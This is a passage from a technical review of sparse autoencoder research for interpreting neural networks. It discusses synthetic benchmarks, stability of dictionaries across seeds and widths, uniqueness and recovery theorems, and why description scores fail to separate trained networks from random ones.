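An SAE with enough latents can have the same problem if too few of them can be active at a time. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each is active on 40% of inputs, so two are active on average, and one is correlated with the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five features.

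The researchers then started an SAE from the correct solution and lowered the average to 1.8, and training moved the SAE away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of the shared feature, with the same sign as the correlation.

A larger test had 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. With five active latents, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, so the wrong dictionary had the lower loss. With 18 active latents, the SAE also mixed features, but many of its latents were still correct.

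Starting training with too few active latents was also worse than starting with too many. An SAE that began with 20 and gradually moved to the correct number, 11, still found the right features, but one that began with two did not fully recover even after reaching 11.

A simple example shows why training favours latents that mix features. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, each with value 1 when active, and only one latent can be active per input. The first feature occurs alone with probability P₁, and both occur together with probability P₁₂. Tilting the first latent towards the second feature by a small angle θ increases the expected squared error by about P₁θ² through inputs with only the first feature, but reduces it by about 2P₁₂θ through inputs with both. For a small enough θ, the reduction is larger than the increase, so the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum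 of the error.

This argument applies even to independent features, as long as they are sometimes active together. Yet the trained SAEs in the five-feature experiment mixed features only when the features were correlated. The difference is probably due to BatchTopK, which sets no fixed limit on the number of active latents for each input. It works more like a threshold, dropping weak activations regardless of what else is active. If the features are independent, the dropped part is unrelated to the other latents, and the offset can absorb its average.

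Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active latents. *Sparse but Wrong* shows that this can be misleading, because a dictionary that perfectly matches the true features would look worse than one whose latents mix features whenever too few latents are allowed to be active.

The paper proposes measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder vectors instead. Mixed latents share components, so this average should rise as mixing gets worse. In the toy data, it was lowest at the true number of active features, or near it when 50 features had to share 40 dimensions. The estimate of 200 to 250 active latents for Gemma-2-2B comes from this check and from tests on labelled concepts. On another layer of the same model, the average was nearly constant over a wide range of active latents, so the method is better at ruling out numbers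 that are much too low than at finding the best one.

### A benchmark with all the difficulties at once

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) combines these complications in one large dataset. The dataset has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. Some features are far more common than others. About two thirds of them belong to 128 trees, in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and siblings are never active together. Features outside the trees are also correlated, but more weakly. The cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, which the researchers estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

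None of the five kinds of SAE trained with 4,096 latents recovered the features well enough to detect them reliably. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with an F1 score of about 0.88 for detecting when the matched feature was active. Supervised linear classifiers for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the information was available in the activations. With more active latents, the SAEs missed fewer occurrences of features but produced more false positives.

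SAEs that use matching pursuit had the best reconstruction, but they learned poor dictionaries and detected features poorly. When the researchers put the same features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well. A flexible encoder can apparently combine wrong decoder vectors to fit the interference between features. This complicates the case for multistep encoders, which worked well when they had an accurate dictionary.

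The ranking of the other methods is less certain. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also includes a SynthSAEBench test, with its own training settings, in which TopK recovered the features best and Matryoshka worst. With K = 100, the mean maximum cosine similarity was 0.825 for TopK and 0.375 for Matryoshka, although Matryoshka still explained 84% of the variance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE that fails on their data is unlikely to work on a real language model, because the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly in their data. They conclude that the bottleneck is in SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis. Their results are a serious warning because they show that SAEs can fail even when all the features are linear. But real networks may also violate the hypothesis, which would add a second problem.

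The SAEs are also deliberately too narrow, with one latent for every four features. Hedging alone should therefore keep the loss from favouring a clean dictionary, whichever optimiser is used. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso accept this because they think that SAEs for language models are always too narrow and that a good method should work anyway.

A high score on SynthSAEBench would be harder to interpret than a low one. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they depend on one another, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. If a method succeeded, we could expect it to work on a real network only as far as the network resembled the benchmark. Even a low score wouldn't prove that the method would fail on a real network, which might arrange related features in a way that makes them easier to recover than random directions do.

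Researchers can also use synthetic features to check whether the tests used on language models measure recovery of the true features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the same data and compared how well each recovered the true features with its scores on synthetic versions of tests from SAEBench. One of these, Spurious Correlation Removal, involves training a deliberately biased classifier and checking whether switching off certain latents removes the bias. When many latents were switched off, SAEs that recovered the true features less well tended to score higher.

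On Gemma-2-2B, scores on this test and the related Targeted Probe Perturbation, measured with 500 latents switched off, fell during training. Chanin advises against using either test. The comparison of GBA with other SAEs included tests of this kind, so GBA's low scores on them may be weak evidence about its quality.

### Latents that match a feature but never respond to it

Cosine similarity compares only directions, so a latent can match a feature almost perfectly and still stay off whenever the feature is present. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) looked for such cases in a toy network that compresses 32 features into eight dimensions. The network dropped the ten least important features and kept 22.

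Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the compressed activations. As K rose from 4 to 13, the reconstruction error fell from about 0.011 to 0.0003, but the share of the 22 features with a match of at least 0.9 fell from 100% to 11%, which is about what random vectors would achieve.

Bal then intervened on the latent closest to each feature. Switching the latent off should reduce the network's output for that feature and leave the others nearly unchanged, while forcing it on should raise the same output. In the SAE with K = 4, switching off the median latent had an effect on its own feature 169 times as large as its average effect on the others.

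In 17 of the poor SAE's 22 matched pairs, the latent never fired when the feature was present. The abstract reports this as up to 77% of recovered features being "causally inert", but the 22 pairs include features that were not recovered, and the paper identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the 0.9 threshold. When Bal repeated the experiment with fully deterministic training, the latent never fired for 3 of 18 recovered features in the poor SAE and 2 of 22 in the good one. The poor SAE had recovered only two or three features the first time, so these counts vary widely between runs.

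All five inert matches in the repeat had the same cause. The toy network had stored pairs of features along opposite directions, as the networks of Elhage and colleagues sometimes did. The score ignored the sign of the cosine similarity, so one latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both features in a pair. Since the SAE's activations can't be negative, that latent could respond to only one of them. Forcing it to a negative value raised the output for the other feature, but the SAE never produces such a value.

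A signed comparison would have rejected all five matches. Bal also looked only at the closest latent for each feature, so another latent pointing the right way may have been active instead. The audit is therefore a good reason to keep the sign and check that a latent fires, but it is weak evidence that well-trained SAEs fail to represent these features. In a small follow-up on GPT-2 with a threshold of 0.5, only seven of 83 concepts passed, and the latent for one of them never fired.

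### Chess and Othello

Board games offer a compromise between synthetic data and ordinary language models. A model trained only on lists of moves learns its own internal representation, but a simple program can work out the position on the board after every move. In 2024, Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on models of chess and Othello and used the positions as labels. One label might be "there is a knight on f3".

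They scored the SAEs on coverage and board reconstruction. Coverage is the best F1 score that any single latent achieves for each property of the board, averaged over the properties. Board reconstruction measures how much of the whole position can be read from latents that are highly precise indicators of some property. The SAEs captured many properties but did not match linear classifiers trained on the labels, much as in SynthSAEBench.

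These labels describe the board, and the network may store the same information in another form. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that an Othello model represents a piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A black piece switches between those two categories after every normal turn, so an SAE with a perfect latent for "this square holds the current player's piece" would do badly on a test of whether the piece was black.

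## Comparing dictionaries across random seeds, widths and datasets

Programs can't label ordinary text as fully as they can label a chess position, so studies of language models often measure how stable dictionaries are across seeds, widths and datasets instead of checking them against labels.

### What a comparison can rule out

Two runs that both recover every true feature must agree with each other. If a latent from each run has a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the same feature, each lies within 22 degrees of that feature. The two latents are then within 44 degrees of each other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.71. Suppose each SAE has exactly one latent per feature, and each run recovers a share r of the features this accurately. Then at least a share 2r − 1 of the features have matching latents in both runs. If only 42% of the latents match, r is at most 71%.

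An SAE with more latents than there are true features can recover every feature and still place the extra latents differently in each training run. An SAE with too few latents might learn a different subset of the true features each time, so few latents would match across runs even if every one were correct. Low agreement therefore means that full recovery isn't guaranteed, but it doesn't show that any particular latent is wrong.

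High agreement is harder to interpret, because runs with the same loss can make the same mistake. They may also agree for a more trivial reason, such as a shared random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team told them every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Another group had used these SAEs to match latents between neighbouring layers, and its results probably depend on the shared seed.

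### Changing only the random seed

In their main experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of one feedforward layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

To compare them, Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder rows and once on the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared.

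The share of latents without a counterpart fell only slowly with more runs. With nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in an average SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight SAEs. The best-fitting curve levelled off above zero, which suggests that some latents would remain unique however many SAEs one trained, though nine runs are few for this extrapolation.

Many of the unmatched latents were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent, then tested how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Latents found in more runs scored higher on average, but many unmatched ones also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. Someone who trained a single SAE could easily find this latent convincing without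 suspecting that it would be absent from a run with another seed.

Agreement fell as the SAEs got wider or had more active latents, and rose with longer training. On GPT-2, SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activation space, not a complete list of the features the network uses.

Some of the disagreement between runs may arise because they find the same subspace but divide it into different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that each latent would reappear in another run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and for the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface forms of text. In a synthetic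 model, SAEs could recover a feature's low-dimensional subspace in every run but represent it with different latents each time, much as the three vectors at 120 degrees can rotate within their plane.

The instability therefore matters less for reconstructing activations than for naming individual variables. Similar performance does not imply similar latents, as the subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes.

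### Moving latents between SAEs of different widths

Even if every seed gave the same result, the dictionary could depend on its width. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether any width gives a set of latents that is unique, complete and atomic (made of latents that cannot be broken down further). They trained eight SAEs with an L1 penalty on one layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304.

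Their method, called stitching, adds latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. Let r be the narrower SAE's reconstruction error on some input. Adding a latent with unit decoder vector v and activation c changes the squared error from ‖r‖² to

‖r − cv‖² = ‖r‖² − 2c(v · r) + c²

Adding the new latent reduces the error on that input only if v · r is greater than c/2, so the narrower SAE must have missed more than half of what the latent contributes. If the narrower SAE already represents the same information, the reconstruction includes it twice and the error rises.

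Leask and colleagues added latents from a wider SAE to a narrower one. Some latents reduced the narrower SAE's error and others did not, and the researchers could usually predict which would from the decoder vectors. On GPT-2, latents tended to reduce the error if their cosine similarity to the closest latent in the narrower SAE was below 0.7, and the researchers called these novel latents. The SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 that were novel compared with the SAE half as wide, including one for the phrase "make sure". Adding the novel latents to the narrower SAE lowered its squared error by almost 10%.

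The remaining latents, called reconstruction latents, could replace similar ones in the narrower SAE. Swapping them in usually reduced the number of active latents. Some replaced a single broader latent, as in ordinary feature splitting, but others resembled several of the narrower SAE's latents. For example, a wide SAE might have a latent for blue squares where a narrow one has separate latents for blue and for square.

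The cosine threshold can misclassify such combinations. A latent that points equally along three perpendicular directions has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even if the narrower SAE already had latents for all three. The stitching test would reveal this mistake, because adding the latent would raise the error. The right threshold also varies between models, and Leask and colleagues lowered it to 0.4 for Gemma 2.

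### An SAE trained on another SAE's dictionary

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations more directly by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder vectors of one of the GPT-2 SAEs. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each decoder vector. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that seemed to represent scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

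Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of a 3,072-latent SAE trained on GPT-2's activations in the usual way.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors. Random directions in 768 dimensions would not compress nearly this well, so the latents share components. But the remaining 45% might contain whatever is specific to Einstein.

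Shared components also have two possible explanations. The SAE may have combined several true features into one latent to reduce the number of active latents. Or GPT-2 may have a single Einstein feature whose direction is close to those for other scientists and other Germans. The meta-SAE could find shared components in either case. The stitching results are stronger evidence because they show that the narrow SAEs miss information that wider ones capture.

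### Consistency as a goal

*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should treat agreement between runs as a standard measure of quality and try to improve it. If latents change with the seed, researchers have to describe them again for every new SAE, and results about individual latents are hard to replicate. The paper measures agreement as the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder vectors under the best one-to-one matching.

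Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. The best TopK SAEs scored about 0.80, which is the average similarity of matched latents rather than the share of latents that matched. For one pair of runs, 83% of the matched pairs had a similarity above 0.58. They tried several settings for each kind of SAE and kept the one with the highest agreement, so 0.80 reflects what tuning can achieve more than what an ordinary SAE would score.

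Common latents were much more consistent than rare ones. Latents active on fewer than 2.4 tokens per million had an average similarity of 0.51 with their partners, while those active on more than 26,700 per million averaged 0.96. Matched latents with more similar vectors also tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated how closely their descriptions agreed on a scale from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose from 1.7 for the least similar vectors to 8.3 for the most similar.

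The theory offered for these results is weaker. Song and colleagues apply a uniqueness theorem for k-sparse codes and argue that TopK training pushes an SAE towards meeting the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires about k times the square of the number of possible supports in inputs, or about 10^200 inputs for an SAE with 16,384 latents and 32 active. Their argument also requires the encoder to recover every sparse code exactly from its decoded output. O'Neill and colleagues use a rank argument to show that a one-pass encoder can't do this for an overcomplete dictionary, so the theorem does not explain the agreement in Song and colleagues' experiments.

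Their synthetic data show that agreement between runs and recovery of the true features can differ. With 160 latents for 80 features, the average similarity between the true features and their matched latents was 0.95, but the similarity between runs was only 0.77. The surplus latents count in the comparison between runs but not in the comparison with the true features. With 80 latents for 800 features, both scores were lower, at 0.75 for recovery and 0.60 for agreement.

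Song and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on recovery, but agreement can exceed recovery. Wang and colleagues trained ordinary TopK-style SAEs on 100 synthetic features in 80 dimensions, with one latent per feature. Similarity averaged 0.57 between runs, but only 0.48 between the runs and the true features.

### Building agreement into the SAE

One way to seek agreement between dictionaries is to give the SAE less freedom to vary. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires each decoder vector to be a weighted average of data points, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. To keep the number of weights manageable, it replaces the data points with 32,000 cluster centres, which stay fixed during training. A relaxed version lets each decoder vector move a short distance away from its average.

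On the image model DINOv2, the relaxed version had an average similarity of 0.927 between runs, compared with 0.542 for an ordinary TopK SAE. Both explained about 89% of the variance, so the relaxed version made the latents more reproducible with almost no loss of accuracy.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that the latents are correct. In the published pseudocode, the weights start as an identity matrix, which places each decoder vector on its own cluster centre, so runs that use the same centres would begin with the same dictionary. The learned vectors also have a lot in common. The reported stable rank of 5.9 implies that a single direction accounts for about 17% of the dictionary's total squared length, compared with 0.7% for the TopK SAE.

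Other results from Fel and colleagues show that a stable dictionary can still fit the data poorly. Convex non-negative matrix factorisation, an older method that also builds its dictionary from data points, scored 0.933 for stability but explained only 55% of the variance.

Fel and colleagues also made collages of four known objects, passed them through image models and checked whether some latent indicated the presence of each object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal SAE was right about 94% of the time, compared with 81% for TopK. Always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, depending on the number of possible objects. This result supports the archetypal SAE more directly than its stability does, though an object in a collage may not correspond to a single feature of the network.

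Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE gives every latent a fixed place in a sequence. It has to reconstruct the input with the first latent, the first two, the first three and so on, whereas a Matryoshka SAE uses only a few nested sizes. The ordered SAE's loss averages the error over all these reconstructions. Early latents contribute to more of them, so putting the most useful latents first lowers the loss.

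On the synthetic data with 100 features, using an ordered SAE raised similarity between runs from 0.57 to 0.66 and similarity to the true features from 0.48 to 0.81. But the ordered SAE also had less than a third of the ordinary SAE's reconstruction error, so better optimisation may explain part of the gain, especially since Wang and colleagues froze its latents one at a time during training.

The SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B had 4,096 latents, none of them frozen. The ordered SAE's early latents were more stable than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen sizes, but its average stability over the whole dictionary was lower. The advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 latents. Results on Pythia-70M were similar for two different text collections. Ordering therefore seems to make a core of important latents more reproducible and the rest less reproducible.

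### A uniqueness theorem for smaller dictionaries

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that even if a network had a single correct dictionary, SAEs would differ in just the ways researchers observe.

The analysis assumes that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly, so x = Az, with n true features and at most k active. A must satisfy the lower bound in the restricted isometry property, which means that for some constant γ > 0, ‖Ac‖ ≥ γ‖c‖ for every code c with up to 2k nonzero entries. Every set of k features must also occur together on some inputs, with values that don't all fit in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

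Now suppose that another dictionary with m vectors meets the same isometry condition and reproduces every input exactly, using at most k′ non-negative activations. Peng and colleagues prove that:

- k′ is at least k.
- If m = n and k′ = k, the dictionary and its codes are the true ones, up to order.
- If m is smaller than n, k′ is at least 2k.

The last result, which is new, means that removing just one vector from the true dictionary doubles the number of active latents some inputs need, even if all the remaining vectors can change.

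The proof assigns to each feature the vectors that the other dictionary uses to represent it. Any k features occur together, so they are assigned at most k′ vectors in total. Any set of up to 2k features is linearly independent, so it must be assigned at least as many vectors as it has features. If k′ were less than 2k, a combinatorial lemma would extend this lower bound to sets of any size. By Hall's marriage theorem, each feature could then be matched with a different vector, so m would have to be at least n.

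For SAEs, the theorem has the same drawbacks as earlier uniqueness results, since it requires every combination of k features to occur and reconstruction to be exact. It also doesn't cover SAEs that are both wider than the true dictionary and allowed more active latents.

### Common features first

The recovery principle, the central result of the paper, deals with inexact dictionaries that are too small. Let pᵢ be the probability that feature i is active, and number the features from the most to the least common. Define

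T(m) = pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ

This is the average number of active features per input that are not among the m most common. Suppose that a dictionary of m vectors has a squared error within a constant factor of the best possible for its size, using at most k active latents. Then there is a constant C, which does not depend on m or n, such that the dictionary recovers every feature with

pᵢ ≥ C T(m)

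A feature counts as recovered here if some decoder vector points almost exactly along it and some latent, with a suitable threshold, is active on almost the same inputs as the feature. As m grows, T(m) shrinks, so the guarantee covers more of the common features.

The theorem assumes that exactly k features are active on every input and that their values vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. It also assumes that each of any two features sometimes occurs without the other, which rules out nesting.

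A dictionary containing the m most common features has an expected squared error of at most k T(m), so the learned dictionary can't do much worse. If pᵢ is large compared with this error, the learned dictionary must reconstruct most inputs containing feature i well. Peng and colleagues show that the dictionary then has k vectors spanning nearly the same subspace as the k active features. Intersecting these subspaces isolates feature i, as in Hillar and Sommer's proof.

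### How many features the theorem covers

The guarantee is much weaker than the general idea. If pᵢ falls in proportion to 1/i², T(m) falls in proportion to 1/m, so the condition holds only for i up to about √(m/C). For m = 4,096, that is at most 64 features, because C is greater than 1. For a power law with exponent α above 1, the number of features that meet the condition grows as m^(1 − 1/α). Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, for which this number hardly grows with m.

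The condition is strict. If inputs contain on average at least one active feature outside the m most common, T(m) is at least 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing in that case.

The constant C is also too large to be useful. With the choices made in the published proof, it exceeds 10^3000 for k = 32. A better proof could surely reduce it, but for now the theorem gives no numerical prediction for a real SAE. It shows only that, in principle, the assumptions imply that common features are recovered.

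Simulations suggest that SAEs can do far better than the bound. Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 4,096 synthetic features in 512 dimensions, with eight active at a time. With a power law of exponent 1.6 and the correct number of active latents, 94% to 96% of latents at each width had counterparts in every wider SAE, judged by the correlation between their activations.

### The version for nested features

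Peng and colleagues prove a separate theorem for nested features, which they model as families of one parent and two children. A child is active only when its parent is, and the parent is always active with exactly one child. If a family is common enough compared with the families outside the m/3 most common, a near-optimal dictionary has three different latents, one matching the activity of each feature in the family.

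This concerns only when the latents are active. The directions remain ambiguous, as in the earlier example of "dog" and "animal".

The apparent conflict between this result and the argument that separate latents for nested features are never optimal comes from different assumptions. That argument relies on an L1 penalty, whereas Peng and colleagues use a fixed limit on the number of active latents, so an SAE gains nothing from using fewer. They also let a child feature be more strongly active than its parent. Absorption subtracts some of the child's activation from the parent's, which would give negative values in that case. Whether a real network ever represents "labrador" more strongly than "dog" is an empirical question.

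Peng and colleagues use this theory to explain feature splitting. Suppose "pet" has two children, "cat" and "dog", with perpendicular directions. An SAE with only one latent for these features would learn a mixture dominated by "pet", which is active for both animals. With two latents, it would learn "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", and no latent would be active for all pets. With three, it could learn the parent and both children separately, so the "pet" latent would return.

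The last step depends on how the values vary. If every active feature has the value 1, two latents already reconstruct every input perfectly with one active latent per input. A third latent reduces the error only if the strength of "pet" varies separately from that of "cat" and "dog".

### The tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which turn a whole text into a single vector of 3,072 or 4,096 numbers. They used about 90 million texts to train TopK SAEs at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. For each pair of widths, they matched as many decoder vectors as possible one-to-one, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 within each match. They called a latent persistent if it had a partner in every wider SAE.

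At width 4,096, 72.6% of the latents for Gemini and 69.4% of those for Nemotron were persistent. When Peng and colleagues instead matched latents by the correlation between their activations, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. The two criteria can give substantially different results. For example, Nelson and colleagues' synthetic runs had nearly the same dictionary but shared fewer than half of their active latents.

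Persistence was lower at other widths. At width 512, it was 59% for Gemini and 51% for Nemotron. At width 32,768, it was 48% for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron, even though there were only two wider SAEs to match.

To compare datasets, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five mixtures of the texts. Some pairs of mixtures shared datasets, and others had none in common. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched across pairs, compared with at most 15% for principal components.

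To test nested features, they used labels for the first letters of words, for countries and continents, and for the classification of species. They chose the best single latent for each label on one half of the data and tested it on the other half. The average F1 score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072 for every level of each hierarchy.

As predicted, the parent latent for words starting with "a" disappears as the dictionary widens, then returns. At width 512, one latent was active on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". At width 2,048, the best latent for "a" was active on only 24% of the "ab" words and 34% of the "ap" words. At width 131,072, the best latent was active on 95% of the "ab" words and 93% of the "ap" words.

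Peng and colleagues also found 114,762 parent–child pairs in the widest Gemini SAE, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. They required a parent to be active on roughly 70% of its child's inputs. Dorrell found no strictly nested pairs in a GPT-2 SAE, but strict nesting requires the parent to be active on all of its child's inputs, so the two results are compatible.

### Width and sparsity changed together

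These SAEs differed in their number of active latents (K) as well as in width. K was 32 up to width 4,096, 64 from 8,192 to 32,768, and 128 for the two widest. When Peng and colleagues replaced the SAEs of width 4,096 with versions that had a K of 128, persistence fell to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron. Both figures are still above half, so the change in K does not account for most of the persistence.

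The number of active latents, K, matters more for nested features. When K was 128 at every width, the dip in the recovery of "a" disappeared. The narrower SAEs therefore seem to lose the parent latent mainly because K is too small, and the latent's return at width 131,072 may be due as much to the larger K as to the extra latents.

### Reading the percentages side by side

The studies that reported 30% and 94% measured different things, so their figures do not contradict each other. The table compares only SAEs of the same width trained on the same data.

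| Study | SAE and network | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 131,072 latents, Llama 3 8B | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | TopK, 32,768 latents, Pythia-160M | Same partner for encoder and decoder, both at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Peng and colleagues | TopK, 32,768 latents, Gemini embeddings | One-to-one, decoder at least 0.7 | 54.5% |
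| Peng and colleagues | TopK, 4,096 latents, Gemini embeddings | One-to-one, decoder at least 0.7 | 87.0% |
| Leask and colleagues | L1, several widths, GPT-2 | Closest decoder vector above 0.7 | 94% |
| Song and colleagues | TopK, 16,384 latents, Pythia-160M | Average decoder similarity, one-to-one | 0.80 |

Leask and colleagues' rule is the most lenient of those that count matches, because it lets several latents share a partner. Their SAEs also used an L1 penalty, and Paulo and Belrose found such SAEs to be more stable. Chen and colleagues' figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B, less than 1%, is far lower than any of these, but they counted only matches with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

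Different rules don't fully explain the gap between the two studies' results. Paulo and Belrose report an average similarity of 0.72 for latents whose encoder and decoder matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so their overall average must be below Song and colleagues' 0.80. The narrower dictionary, the tuned settings and the different part of the network could all contribute to this difference.

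The studies do agree that wider SAEs are less consistent across seeds. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, agreement between seeds fell from 91.8% at width 512 to 54.5% at width 32,768. They did not repeat the comparison at width 131,072, although they use the latents of that SAE as stand-ins for the true features when analysing narrower ones. Latents can still persist across widths, because a wide SAE may contain most of what a narrow one learned, along with tens of thousands of latents that depend on the seed.

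### Other reasons why SAEs might agree

Peng and colleagues' results fit their theory, but the theory guarantees so little persistence that 70% does not precisely confirm it. Other explanations predict similar results. For example, a latent for a common pattern gets more training examples, so separate runs are more likely to settle on the same direction for it, whether or not the network has a matching feature. At widths of 16,384 and above, persistent latents were much more common than the others, as both explanations predict.

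Comparing datasets is a stricter test than comparing seeds. If an SAE merged two features only because they occurred together in one collection of texts, a different collection might separate them. Changing the dataset would not expose absorption, however, because labradors are dogs in every dataset. Principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since they depend on the overall variance of the data and must be perpendicular. Cluster centres would be a harder baseline, because similar kinds of text could produce similar clusters in both datasets.

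It is also uncertain how far the results extend to the layers inside language models, which SAE research usually studies. An embedding model's final output summarises a whole text, while a layer inside a language model holds intermediate results for each token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next test.

They also compared the widest SAEs for the two embedding models with each other. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents, or 8%, had a counterpart in the other model with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. These included latents for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may build their representations from the same features. The matches could also reflect categories that are easy to find in the texts, since both SAEs processed the same ones. To tell whether a network uses a latent,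 researchers have to change the latent's activation and see how the network's output changes.

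## Tests on real networks against baselines, labelled concepts and interventions

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features, so they use three tests. They measure how easily a person or another model can describe a latent, measure how closely its activity follows a labelled concept, and change its activation to see the effect. A latent can pass any of these tests without matching a variable of the network.

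### What descriptions, labels and interventions can miss

Description scores, like those of Cunningham and colleagues, measure how well a short description of a latent predicts where the latent is active. A high score means that the latent follows a pattern that can be put into words, but it doesn't show that the network uses the pattern. A low score is also inconclusive, since a network may well have features that people have no words for.

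The description of an accurate latent can also be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found a latent in an SAE for Gemma-2-9B that identified Italian entries in a dataset with an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. The latent's automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

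Tests with labelled concepts avoid such descriptions. In sparse probing, researchers pick the one or few latents that best separate text with a concept from text without it, then train a simple classifier on those latents. This tests only labelled concepts, and the network may use different categories, as the Othello models did instead of classifying pieces as black or white. In an SAE with tens of thousands of latents, some will also correlate with almost any label by chance.

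In a typical intervention, researchers compute the code for an activation vector x, change the activation of latent i from cᵢ to some value α, and leave everything else in place, including the part of x that the SAE can't reconstruct. The result is

x + (α − cᵢ)dᵢ

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector. If the network's output changes, this direction matters to the network. But suppose that a₁ makes a model write about dogs and a₂ makes it write about parks. A latent along a₁ + a₂ would make it write about dogs in parks, which could easily pass for the effect of a single feature.

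The formula also shows that this kind of intervention mainly tests the decoder vector. Description scores and sparse probing depend only on when a latent is active, so they mainly test the encoder. A latent can therefore steer a model well but miss most occurrences of its concept, or detect the concept well but have a decoder vector that points in the wrong direction.

### SAEs trained on random networks

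If description scores measure what a network has learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In one version they kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and in another they replaced those too. They also tested the models with their original weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared.

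For each version, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 times as many latents as dimensions and 32 active at a time. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score the descriptions, they showed the same model passages with highlighted tokens and had it judge which highlights fitted the description.

In the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones, while the control stayed near chance. The gap between random and trained networks was wider in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

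Latents in a random network can be easy to describe because the text has sparse structure. Every occurrence of the word "trainers" starts with the same vector, even if that vector is random, and later layers transform it without erasing it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for "trainers", as one did in layer 12 of the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model.

For a single linear layer, this takes one line of algebra. If x = Az, multiplying by a random weight matrix M gives

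Mx = (MA)z

The code z is the same as before, and only the directions have changed. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers with a ReLU may also preserve this structure, or even make activations look sparser than the input.

In a sense, the SAE recovered something real, because a random network's activations do contain the identity of each token. The experiment shows that a good average description score is not evidence that the latents reflect learned computation. It doesn't show that SAEs invent structure or that they find nothing more in trained networks.

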